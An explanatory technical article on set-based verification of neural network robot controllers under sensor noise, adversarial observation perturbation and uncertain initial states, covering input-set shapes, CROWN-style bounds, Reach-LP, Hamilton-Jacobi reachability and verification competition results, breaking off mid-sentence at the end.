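# Input uncertainty in neural networks that run robots: sensor noise, adversarial perturbation and unknown initial conditions

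## How a robot's network gets its inputs, and what an input set is

Drones, self-driving cars and walking robots use onboard neural networks to turn sensor readings into estimates of their surroundings or commands for their motors. The readings are never exact, an attacker may alter what the sensors record, and the operators know the robot's starting position only to within some margin. A reliable statement about the robot's behaviour therefore has to account for many possible inputs at once.

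Set-based analysis replaces the single uncertain input with an input set, which contains every input that the analysis treats as possible at that moment. A program then computes bounds that hold for every member of the set, such as a range that contains the network's command or a region that contains the robot. Control engineers have computed such regions for conventional controllers for decades. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) is one of the papers that extended this technique to robots controlled by neural networks.

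### One cycle of the loop

A robot of this kind repeats the same cycle many times a second. It is in some true state, say a position and a velocity. Its sensors measure that state and produce an observation. The network takes the observation and returns a command, the motors carry it out, the robot moves, and the cycle starts again from the new state. Everett and colleagues call the arrangement a neural feedback loop. Other papers, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes, call it a neural network control system. Three equations describe one step:

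x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

u(t) = network(y(t))

Here x(t) is the true state at step t, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The network receives the observation y(t) and returns the command u(t). The matrix A describes how the state would develop without any command, B describes how a command changes the state, and c collects known outside influences, such as gravity for a drone. C describes which parts of the state the sensors measure. Sensor noise, v(t), is the difference between a sensor's reading and the true value. Process noise, w(t), is a disturbance of the motion, such as wind or wheel slip.

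A cart on a straight track illustrates the equations. Its state is a position and a velocity, its command is an acceleration, and one step lasts one second. The new position is the old position plus the velocity plus half the acceleration, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus the acceleration. If the only sensor is a laser that measures distance along the track, C keeps the position and drops the velocity.

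### Where each source of error enters

Sensor noise enters in v(t). Within one cycle, it changes the observation, which changes the command and then the next state. In a simulated flight of a four-rotor drone, Everett and colleagues let each of the six measured quantities (three positions and three velocities) be off by up to 0.001, and added process noise of up to 0.005.

An attacker can alter y(t) directly, after the sensor outputs it, or change the scene so that a working sensor delivers a misleading observation. Neither changes the true state. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. The adversary shifts the obstacle's observed position, so the robot's network receives an input showing free space where the obstacle is, and an ordinary controller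 steers into it. An opponent who pushes the robot or changes the friction under its wheels attacks the motion instead, and that attack is modeled in w(t) or the matrices.

Uncertainty about the robot's starting state enters only once, through x(0), but every later state depends on x(0). The initial set contains every state in which the robot may start.

Process noise w(t), such as a gust of wind, does not change the network's input y(t), but it moves the robot, which changes x(t+1) and therefore y(t+1). That later input need not be wrong, since the sensor may correctly measure where the wind has carried the robot. An analysis of a single decision can therefore leave out w(t), but an analysis of a whole run has to include it, because every gust so far has helped determine which inputs are now possible.

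Some current models include only part of this list. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the loop by its initial states, the permitted disturbances of its motion, a goal and a set of unsafe states, and the network reads x(t) itself. This definition omits sensor noise and tampered observations, so a proof about such a system does not cover them unless someone adds them.

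### A set or a probability distribution

There are two main ways to model an unknown error. A probabilistic model gives every possible error a likelihood. The other kind of model assumes only limits on the error, which engineers then call unknown but bounded. *The Invariant Zonotopic Set-Membership Filter for State Estimation on Groups* (2025) draws this distinction for estimating a robot's state, where the widely used Kalman filter relies on the statistics of the noise and set-based filters use only its bounds. The loop equations above follow the bounded approach. The noise has some distribution, but the analysis uses only the smallest and largest values it can take.

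A distribution can support a statement such as "fewer than one run in a million ends in a collision", but only if it is accurate, including at the extremes, where data are scarcest. If every error stays inside a set, that set can support the statement that no run ends in a collision. This approach doesn't require likelihoods, which helps when the errors have no useful statistics. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024), set-based estimation still applies to noise that is not random, as long as the bound is valid. Errors chosen by an attacker are the clearest example, since he has no reason to choose the common ones.

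Using an input set makes the analysis pessimistic, because a combination of errors that might occur once in the robot's lifetime counts as much as an everyday one. Some noise, such as noise with a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, also has no limits. An engineer can cut it off at a chosen level, but there is always a small probability that the noise will exceed that level. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) estimates a system's parameters from data with this kind of noise. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability, and the guarantees for a controller designed from it are also probabilistic rather than absolute.

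Even extensive testing does not amount to a bound for every member of the input set. If one start in 10,000 leads to a crash, a thousand randomly chosen test runs will miss it about nine times out of ten. As Lew and Pavone (2020) explain in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, the simulated states all lie inside the region the robot can reach, and the outline around them is certain to approach the outline of that region only as the number of samples grows without limit. After any finite number of runs, the robot could still hit a wall just beyond the sampled states. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) say in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that simulation is good at finding unforeseen faults but cannot cover every possible scenario, so it gives no formal guarantee.

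### The shapes

An input set usually has infinitely many members, so a program stores a simple shape instead of a list. Suppose the cart's position lies between 0 and 1 metre and its velocity between 0 and 1 metre per second. With position on one axis and velocity on the other, every set of possible states is a region in the plane.

A **box** sets a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, independently of the others. For the cart, the box is the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

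**Norm ball.** A norm ball contains everything within a fixed distance of a given point. One distance for all coordinates makes sense for an image, where every pixel has the same scale. It makes little sense on a robot, whose inputs mix metres, radians and torques. Consider an arm that measures a distance to within 0.1 metres and a joint angle to within 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. A common radius of 0.1 would permit angle errors of almost six degrees, and a common radius of 0.02 would exclude most of the real distance errors. Everett and colleagues ran into this in the collision-avoidance work and gave each coordinate its own radius. With centre x₀ and a list of radii r, the ball is the set of all x with

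‖(x − x₀) / r‖ ≤ 1,

where the division goes coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate that the robot knows exactly gets radius zero, which in the strict definition takes a limit to avoid dividing by it.

The norm determines the ball's shape. Under the maximum norm, only the largest scaled error counts, and the ball is a box. Under the Euclidean norm, it is an ellipse aligned with the axes. Under the 1-norm, which adds the scaled errors, it is a diamond. If a reading is off by 0.08 metres and 0.016 radians, each error is 80 per cent of its radius, so the reading lies inside the box but outside the ellipse and the diamond.

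A **polytope** is a bounded region that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Suppose we also know that the cart's position plus its velocity is at most 1.5. This constraint cuts a corner off the square and leaves a pentagon. A polytope can represent links between coordinates, which a box cannot.

**Ellipsoid.** An ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix Q contains all x with (x − c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ 1. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and Q has 0.25 on its diagonal and 0.15 off it, the ellipsoid is a tilted ellipse that just touches the four sides of the square. It contains the state (0.9, 0.9) but not (0.9, 0.1), so it describes a cart that is probably fast if it is far along. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes that confidence regions of Gaussian distributions have this form, so an ellipsoid is the natural shape for a Gaussian with its tails cut off.

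A **zonotope** is a centre point plus a Minkowski sum of line segments. The Minkowski sum of two sets, written S₁ ⊕ S₂, is the set of all results of adding a member of S₁ to a member of S₂. The same operation is used to add an independent error to an uncertain state. Each segment of a zonotope is defined by a vector called a generator, and runs from minus that vector to plus that vector.

The square is itself a zonotope, with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). If the cart coasts for one second with no command from the network, it travels further the faster it is moving, so the square slants into a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The new zonotope has centre (1, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Wind that accelerates the cart by up to 0.1 metres per second squared in either direction during that time changes its velocity by up to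 0.1 metres per second and its position by up to 0.05 metres. This adds a third generator, (0.05, 0.1), which turns the parallelogram into a hexagon.

These two operations, a linear map followed by a Minkowski sum, make up most of a step in the loop equations, and some shapes are better suited to them than others. The table draws on the comparison by Althoff and colleagues and on the *Manual* by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues for CORA, a toolbox for this kind of computation.

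| Shape in n dimensions | Numbers to store | After a linear map | After a Minkowski sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | needs a larger box | exact |
| Ellipsoid | n(n+3)/2 | exact | needs a larger ellipsoid |
| Polytope with m inequalities | m(n+1) | exact | exact, but expensive |
| Zonotope with p generators | n(p+1) | exact | exact and cheap |

For the coasting cart, the smallest box around the parallelogram runs from 0 to 2 in position and from 0 to 1 in velocity, and it has twice the parallelogram's area.

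### Reachable sets, and what a bound can prove

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the robot could be in at step t, given some start in the initial set and some permitted errors up to that step. R(0) is the initial set, and one pass through the loop takes R(t) to R(t+1). If V is the set of permitted sensor errors, the network's input set at step t is the set of possible observations, C R(t) ⊕ V.

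Engineers compute reachable sets mostly to check a reach-avoid property, meaning that the robot reaches its goal and stays out of unsafe states on the way. Everett and colleagues require the whole reachable set to lie inside the goal at the final step, and the set at every step to avoid that step's unsafe states. Akinwande and colleagues relax the goal requirement slightly by allowing different starting states to reach the goal at different steps.

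Computing R(t) exactly is impractical with a network in the loop, so programs compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. A bound is sound if no permitted input can violate it, and loose if it is much larger than necessary.

Suppose a doorway begins at 1.5 metres and the cart must not crawl through it, so a state is unsafe if its position is at least 1.5 and its velocity is at most 0.25. After the second of coasting in the wind, the slow states in the hexagon have positions of at most 1.3 metres, which proves that the cart is safe. But the smallest box around the hexagon contains the unsafe state (1.8, 0.1). No real cart could be in that state, but a program that stores only the box cannot rule it out, so its proof fails even though the property is true.

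A sound bound can be too loose to prove a true property, but it cannot prove a false one. If the doorway is moved to 1.2 metres, some carts do crawl through it. Those carts' states belong to the reachable set, so they belong to every set that contains it, and any sound bound will overlap the unsafe region, however loose it is. The CORA toolbox's approximate tests have the same asymmetry. A "no overlap" result is guaranteed to be correct, while an "overlap" result may be a false alarm. For tests of whether one set contains another, its 2026 version also returns a certificate, which Althoff and colleagues use to distinguish a real "no" from a failure to decide.

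The choice of shape is not the only cause of looseness. Lew and Pavone give a small example in which each step multiplies the state by the same unknown constant, either 1 or 2. Starting from 1, the state after two steps is 1 or 4. A step-by-step computation that lets the constant change between steps also allows multiplying by 1 and then by 2, which adds the impossible state 2. The same error can occur with a sensor that has a fixed but unknown offset, if the analysis lets the offset change at every reading.

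When a bound is too loose to show whether the system is safe, a verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. It keeps splitting until it proves every piece safe or finds a genuine counterexample in one of them. Akinwande and colleagues build on this approach. Splitting cannot correct an input set that was wrong to begin with. A sound proof covers only the inputs in the set, so wind stronger than the model permits can still carry the cart out of the hexagon. Althoff and colleagues describe a partial remedy called conformance checking, in which engineers compare recordings of the real system with the model and confirm that the model's reachable sets contain all of the recorded behaviour. They still have to assume that the model covers behaviour nobody has recorded.

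## How an input set passes through the network and the control loop

Each pass through the control loop turns one reachable set into the next, and the network is the hardest part to analyze. A program follows the set of input observations through the network's layers to find which commands the network could return, then combines those commands with the equations of motion.

### Interval bounds

A typical layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs y, z = Wy + b, where W contains the weights and b contains a constant for each sum. It then applies an activation function to each sum. Many of the networks that researchers verify use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

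The bounding method that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number in a layer. If the inputs x fill a box with centre c and radii r, the sums Wx + b lie in the box with centre Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so an input between l and u gives an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The outputs therefore lie in another box, which the program uses as the input box for the next layer.

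These interval bounds are sound, but they ignore that neurons share inputs. Suppose y lies between 0 and 1, one neuron returns ReLU(y + 2), another returns ReLU(y + 1), and the network outputs the difference, which is always 1. Interval bounds put the first neuron between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so the difference could be anywhere from 0 to 2. To get 0, y would have to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. In a deep network this overestimation happens at every layer, and the bounds widen quickly.

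### Straight lines around a ReLU

A program can avoid much of this by storing each limit as a linear function of the input. In the example, it would store y + 2 and y + 1, subtract them, and find exactly 1. This is exact as long as the sign of every ReLU's input is known, because each ReLU then either passes its input on or returns zero across the whole input set.

A ReLU whose input may have either sign has a bend in the middle of its range, and no single line describes it. The program encloses it between two lines instead, a step called linear relaxation. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

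upper line = u (z − l) / (u − l)

For z in [−1, 3], the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). It equals the ReLU at both ends and lies 0.75 above it at z = 0. A possible lower line is 0.75z, which touches the ReLU at z = 0 and lies 0.75 below it at both ends. The true output is between the two lines for every z in the interval.

To bound the network's output, the program works back from the last layer to the input, replacing each ReLU with a line. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for a ReLU with a positive weight and the lower line for one with a negative weight. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. For example, the network 2 ReLU(z) − z returns the absolute value of z, so its true output on [−1, 3] runs from 0 to 3. Interval bounds give −3 to 7. The two lines give an upper bound of 1.5(z + 1) − z = 0.5z + 1.5, which is at most 3, and a lower bound of 1.5z − z = 0.5z, which is at least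 −0.5.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalised this procedure into a method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines to be parallel, as they are here. CROWN allows different slopes, and any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Its adaptive version picks slope 1 if the interval extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. On [−1, 3], choosing slope 1 reduces the area between the lines from 3 to 2. Zhang and colleagues measured bounds up to 26 per cent better than Fast-Lin's and extended the method to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the lines.

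The smallest area doesn't always give the best final bound, though. For the absolute value, a lower line of slope 1 gives a lower limit of −1, which is worse than the parallel line's −0.5, while slope 0.5 gives exactly 0. The right slope depends on what the later layers do with the neuron's output. A successor called α-CROWN therefore improves the slopes step by step, the way training improves a network's weights. Every slope it tries gives a sound bound, so it can stop at any time.

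Once the program has a linear function a·y + b of the input, it can compute the maximum over the input set without a search. For a box with centre y₀ and radii r, the maximum is a·y₀ + b + Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ. Other norm balls have similar formulas.

### Exact methods and their cost

An exact method considers the two sides of each ReLU's bend separately. If 30 ReLUs have inputs of uncertain sign, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and the network is linear within each one. Good solvers skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could take several hours on a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. Their relaxed method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, but the limit it computed might be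 loose.

Most leading verifiers now mix the two approaches. They compute relaxed bounds first. If these are inconclusive, they pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, split the problem into one case for each sign, and bound each case again. Each case then uses the ReLU's exact value instead of the two lines, but the verifier has two problems to solve instead of one. Repeating the split enough times gives an exact answer, and for many networks the verifier can stop long before that.

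### Closing the loop

Good bounds on the network are not enough for a robot, as a small example shows. A robot moves along a track, and x(t) is its distance from a mark. Each step follows the equations

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

u(t) = −0.5 ReLU(y(t)) + 0.5 ReLU(−y(t))

One of the two ReLUs is always zero, so the network's command is −0.5y(t), which moves the robot half of the measured distance back towards the mark. The robot starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the sensor reading is off by up to 0.05, and process noise shifts the robot by up to 0.01 per step.

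The obvious approach is to bound the network's output first and then the motion. The observation lies between 0.85 and 1.15, so the command lies between −0.575 and −0.425. This gives the next position a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.575 − 0.01 = 0.315 and an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.425 + 0.01 = 0.685.

Each of those numbers is correct, and the bound on the command is even exact. But the result is much too wide. The lowest position combines the nearest start with the strongest pull, and the network pulls hardest when the robot is far away. To keep that link, the program substitutes the command into the equation of motion before it looks for extremes:

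x(1) = x(0) − 0.5(x(0) + v(0)) + w(0) = 0.5x(0) − 0.5v(0) + w(0)

The highest position is now 0.55 + 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.585. It occurs when the robot starts at 1.1 and the sensor reads 0.05 too low, so the network commands too small a correction. The lowest is 0.415. The interval is 0.17 wide, compared with 0.37 before. The unknown start contributes 0.10 of that width, the sensor 0.05 and the process noise 0.02.

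The difference in width between the two methods grows with every step. Bounding the network and the motion separately multiplies the width by 1.5 at each step, then adds 0.07 for the noise. Keeping the link between them halves the width before adding the same 0.07.

| Step | Width, bounded separately | Width, exact and linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.155 |
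| 3 | 1.01 | 0.148 |
| Long run | grows without limit | 0.14 |

An engineer who saw only the middle column would conclude that the robot might run away, although the controller is in fact stable. The right-hand column approaches 0.14, because that is the width at which halving removes exactly as much as the noise adds. Writing out several steps at once shows why:

x(t) = 0.5ᵗ x(0) + the sum over past steps k of 0.5^(t−1−k) × (w(k) − 0.5v(k))

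The initial uncertainty's contribution to the width of the set halves at each step and is only 0.0002 after ten steps. Sensor errors and gusts add new uncertainty at every step, so their contribution never disappears. Of the final width of 0.14, sensor error causes 0.10 and process noise from the gusts causes 0.04. Knowing the initial state more precisely would shrink the first few sets, but reducing the final width would take a better sensor or weaker gusts.

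The table assumes that the program represents the network exactly, which is easy here until the robot gets close to the mark. At step 4 the observation lies between −0.059 and 0.184, so the inputs to both ReLUs could be positive or negative, and the program must bound the ReLUs with straight lines. The exact width of the next set is 0.142, but parallel lines give 0.187 and CROWN's adaptive slopes give 0.172. If the program uses parallel lines at every step, its bound settles at 0.38, nearly three times the true floor. Splitting each problem into positive and negative observations removes the error completely in this example, because the network is linear on either side of zero.

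### Reach-LP

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) worked out this linked step for systems with any number of states and commands. They point out that separate bounds allow a controller to apply both of its extreme commands in the same state, which it would hardly ever do. The longer journal version by Everett and colleagues calls the method Reach-LP and adds faster formulas and more experiments.

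Reach-LP bounds the next reachable set one direction at a time. A direction is a list of numbers a, and the program maximizes a·x(t+1). For example, the direction for finding the highest position has a 1 for position and a 0 for everything else. The calculation has four steps.

The method first collects all the observations the network could receive, accounting for sensor error, and then uses CROWN to compute linear upper and lower bounds on each command over that set.

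Next, for each command, it uses the upper line if a larger command would push the robot further in direction a, and the lower line otherwise. The chosen lines together form a linear controller, u = Gy + g.

It then substitutes this controller and the sensor equation into the equation of motion:

a·x(t+1) ≤ a·(A + BGC)x(t) + a·BG v(t) + a·w(t) + a·(Bg + c)

Each error now has its own term, so the worst errors are easy to find. The program sets each sensor error to its upper limit if its coefficient in a·BG is positive, and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. It does the same for process noise, using the signs in a. In the track example, A, B and C are all 1 and G is −0.5, so the coefficients are again 0.5 for the position, −0.5 for the sensor error and 1 for the process noise.

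Finally, the program maximises the remaining linear function over the current reachable set. For a polytope this is a linear program, which gives the method its name. For a norm ball, a closed-form expression gives the same answer more than ten times faster.

Sensor error therefore widens the result in two ways, whereas process noise only adds a term to the sum. Sensor error adds its own term and also enlarges the set over which CROWN's linear bounds must hold, which makes those bounds looser.

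A network may output commands that exceed the motors' limits. Everett and colleagues handle this by adding a few layers to the end of the network that clip each command to its minimum and maximum, using two ReLUs per command. CROWN can then treat the limits as part of the network, although it must relax the extra ReLUs as well.

The 2021 experiments include a noise-free test of the cart from the previous section, controlled by a network with two layers of five neurons trained to imitate a conventional controller. Everett and colleagues measured a method's error as the area of its computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated carts, minus one. Over five steps, bounding the network with CROWN and the motion separately gave an error of 654,556. Keeping the two linked reduced the error to 1,590 and took slightly less time. The errors are large partly because the controller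 brings all the carts close together, which makes the box around them tiny. The linked bound is still loose, but dividing the initial set into 16 cells reduced its error to 34.

Before Reach-LP, the best linked method was Reach-SDP, which solves a harder optimisation problem. Reach-SDP got an error of 207 without cells but took 43 seconds. Reach-LP took 0.017 seconds, or 0.26 seconds with cells. On a network with ten layers, Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP needed less than one second. Reach-SDP's bounds also did not cover worst-case noise.

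The drone simulation mentioned in the previous section included both kinds of noise. Its network had two layers of 32 neurons. Reach-LP computed the reachable sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds, so a drone could in principle repeat the calculation while flying. The experiment is weaker evidence about realistic sensors, because its errors were small and had the same fixed limits everywhere. Everett and colleagues describe handling cameras and laser scanners, whose data go straight into perception networks, as an open problem.

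### Links that last longer than one step

Reach-LP keeps the link between state and command within a step, but it then stores the result as a box or a polytope with fixed directions, which loses any other relation between the states. A box becomes too large when the motion rotates the set. Suppose a square of possible states turns by 45 degrees in each step. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but a program that encloses the result in a new upright box after each turn doubles the area each time and ends up with a box 256 times too large. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It occurs in real vehicles because a change of heading turns the set.

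One remedy is to avoid storing a separate shape at each step. Akinwande and colleagues join all the steps into one long graph, with a copy of the network and the equations of motion for each step. In a method they call symbolic reachability, they then compute linear bounds on a late state in terms of the start and all the disturbances up to that point, much as the formula for x(t) above does for the robot on the track. The program still needs a box at every step to set the range over which the linear bounds must hold, so it first runs a method that needs less computation, called concrete reachability, and uses the symbolic one where a proof fails.

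The equations of motion can also be nonlinear, which Reach-LP covers only partly. Its extension to polynomial terms gave noticeably looser sets in an oscillator test. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles continuous-time motion by alternating two tools. CROWN bounds the command at the start of each control interval. The program then holds that command constant and follows the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error margin. Both tools use the same representation, so the command remains linked to the state.

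### Treating the error as an opponent

All the methods so far push a set forward and enlarge it where necessary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure to determine whether an opponent could cause it. The opponent controls everything uncertain and always makes the choice that is worst for the robot. The method is older than neural controllers, but its usual form assumes that the controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts it to robots that observe the state with some error.

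Lin and colleagues' main idea is to treat the robot's controller as fixed. Once the controller is trained, its input determines its output, so an input error affects the motion in a predictable way. The error can then be treated as one more disturbance that the opponent chooses. They assume that the robot's estimate of its state is x + e, where e stays within known limits.

The calculation starts with a safety margin l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is zero or negative in a failure state. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that the opponent can force between time t and the end of the run. At the end, V equals l. Before that, the program finds it by going back in small steps:

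V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(next state, t + Δt) that any permitted error and disturbance can produce

In continuous time, this rule becomes the differential equation that gives the method its name. If V is positive at the start, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure. If V is zero or negative, the calculation can supply the errors that cause failure, which a forward over-approximation does not.

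For a simple controller, the program can find the opponent's best error exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use a verifier to bound the commands the network could return in each state x, given every estimate within the error limits around x. The opponent may then choose any command within those bounds. This gives it slightly too much freedom, so the result is sound but may be pessimistic. However, the bounds are computed separately for each state, which preserves the link between state and command. For the robot on the track, the command in state x would lie within 0.025 of −0.5x, and the next interval would again have a width of 0.17.

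In their first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits that covered a chosen share of them. They proved the aircraft safe for limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent the proof failed, and because the calculation was exact for this controller, this meant that errors within those limits could drive the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the same controller passed at that level. Of the settings that failed, one reacted so strongly to the estimated position that it overcorrected. Another relied so heavily on the estimated heading that the aircraft drifted away while appearing to be aligned.

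In the second case study, a rover drives among obstacles in the lunar night. It tracks its position with a camera, and while its headlights are off, its error limit grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the lights resets the error but uses energy. The rover's network imitates a conventional controller. Bounding the network's commands over a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used the results to work out how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and to create a schedule that switches on the lights only when necessary.

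They also searched for the conventional controller's unsafe starts by running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid point. Random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way, so the simulations missed many starts from which the opponent could cause a collision.

They also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a widely used set-based tool from 2023. The rover had one obstacle to avoid and errors of up to half a metre and 0.1 radians. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second run and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run. Most of the difference comes from the wrapping effect, since NNV drew a new box around its sets at each step. A more careful NNV setting without those boxes still gave a region twice as large as theirs after one second, and became too slow beyond that. The comparison took NNV about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores and the new method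 under half a minute on a graphics processor.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis becomes impractical as the number of state coordinates grows, because the program stores a value for every point on a grid covering all their combinations. The aircraft's three states already required about a million points. At 100 points per coordinate, the six-state drone that Reach-LP handled in 0.11 seconds would need a trillion. The solver also interpolates between grid points, so the guarantee depends on the grid being fine enough. The method is therefore attractive for a rover or a taxiing aircraft described by a few numbers, but for larger systems engineers mostly have to push sets forward instead.

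### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best evidence on single networks comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, an input set, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, extends the 2018 method with adjustable slopes, splitting and the use of graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters.

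Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network comes with only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. Much smaller image networks can be harder. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks trained for robustness. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of the problems overall, and on 14 per cent for the worst network.

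Networks that steer robots are usually small and have few inputs, which makes them easier to analyze. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark, contains 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The original solvers took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

Two of the competition's benchmarks concern control loops, although the tools verify only single networks. The equations of motion are written as additional layers, and the property is chosen so that checking one step is enough. For the robot on the track, suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. After one step it lies between −0.085 and 0.085 for any permitted errors. The robot can therefore never leave the larger interval, and there is no need to compute a hundred reachable sets. In the cersyve benchmark, the tools must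 prove properties of this kind for control tasks with two to six states. In LSNC-ReLU, they must determine whether an energy-like function of a simulated drone's state keeps falling until the drone is stable. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN settled all 80 LSNC-ReLU problems the year before, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Both benchmarks leave out sensor errors.

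A program that implements a sound method can still give a wrong answer because of a bug or a rounding error. In 2026 the competition's judges counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and 955 for an unfinished newcomer. They found none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months, mostly by instructing Anthropic's Claude models to write the code. The competition includes problems with known answers to expose such mistakes. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require any verifier that declares a network safe to supply a proof that another program can check.

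Verifying the whole loop over many steps is still harder than verifying one network. In 2026, the tool by Akinwande and colleagues handled 10 of 12 standard closed-loop problems, more than any other tool in their comparison, but none of the tools could handle a drone with 12 states followed for 50 steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes a method meant to shorten the calculation by working backwards from the goal as well as forwards.

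## Sensor noise as a bounded set

The robot on the track had a sensor that was never off by more than 0.05. Real sensors seldom have such a limit, and a single limit doesn't distinguish between errors that behave differently over time.

Four kinds of sensor supply most of the numbers a mobile robot uses. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses in many directions and times their return to measure distances. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) combines gyroscopes, which measure how fast the robot turns, with accelerometers. A wheel encoder counts small steps of a wheel's rotation. A satellite receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. Cameras are noisy too, but their noise affects thousands of pixels at once and requires other methods.

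### The parts of a sensor's error

Rounding error is the easiest part to bound, because the sensor's design determines it. Suppose a wheel encoder has 1,000 steps per turn and the wheel's circumference is 0.5 metres. Each step is half a millimetre of travel, so a count to the nearest step is off by at most 0.25 millimetres, however far the wheel has turned. A program that uses the distance travelled in each cycle subtracts one count from the next, so each difference can be off by up to 0.5 millimetres. Treating the errors in 100 such differences as unrelated gives a bound of 50 millimetres on their sum, although the sum is still off by at most 0.5 millimetres.

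Random error takes a new, unpredictable value at every reading. A bias is a constant offset, such as the 0.02 degrees per second that a gyroscope reports while the robot stands still. Drift is a slow change in the bias. According to *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025), temperature, impacts and vibration affect an IMU, and its bias also changes after each restart, so an earlier calibration may no longer be correct. A common remedy is to average the readings before the robot moves and subtract that average from later readings, which leaves a smaller unknown bias.

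| Part of the error | What the set permits | Limit at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to steps of size q | a new value at every reading | q/2 |
| Random error | a new value at every reading | r |
| Constant bias | one value for the whole run | β |
| Drift, starting from zero | a change of at most δ per step | δt |

The error of one reading lies in the Minkowski sum of these four intervals, so it is at most q/2 + r + β + δt. The last term grows without limit, which is often too pessimistic. *An improved nonlinear FastEuler AHRS estimation based on the SVDCKF algorithm* (2020) models a gyroscope's drift as decaying towards zero while small disturbances push it away. If the decay has a characteristic time τ and the readings are Δt apart, disturbances of at most δ per step cannot push the drift beyond δτ/Δt. With 100 readings a second and a τ of 100 seconds, this limit is 10,000δ.

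A satellite receiver's error resembles drift more than random error, because the atmosphere delays the signals by an amount that changes over minutes. Errors from reflections are harder to bound, because a signal that bounces off a building travels farther than the straight-line distance, and the extra distance depends on the street. None of these intervals covers a late reading or a signal faked by an attacker.

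### Treating a bias as a fresh error

The simplest program adds β to r and lets the whole error take a new value at every step. This is sound because a constant error is one of the sequences it permits, but how loose it is depends on the control loop.

For the robot on the track, letting the sensor error change at every step does not enlarge the worst case. The network commands a move of half the measured distance back towards the mark, so past sensor errors of the same sign all push the robot in the same direction. A constant bias of 0.05 shifts its resting place by 0.05, which is also the most that changing errors of up to 0.05 can shift it.

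Now suppose the network overcorrects and commands −1.5y(t). The equation of motion becomes

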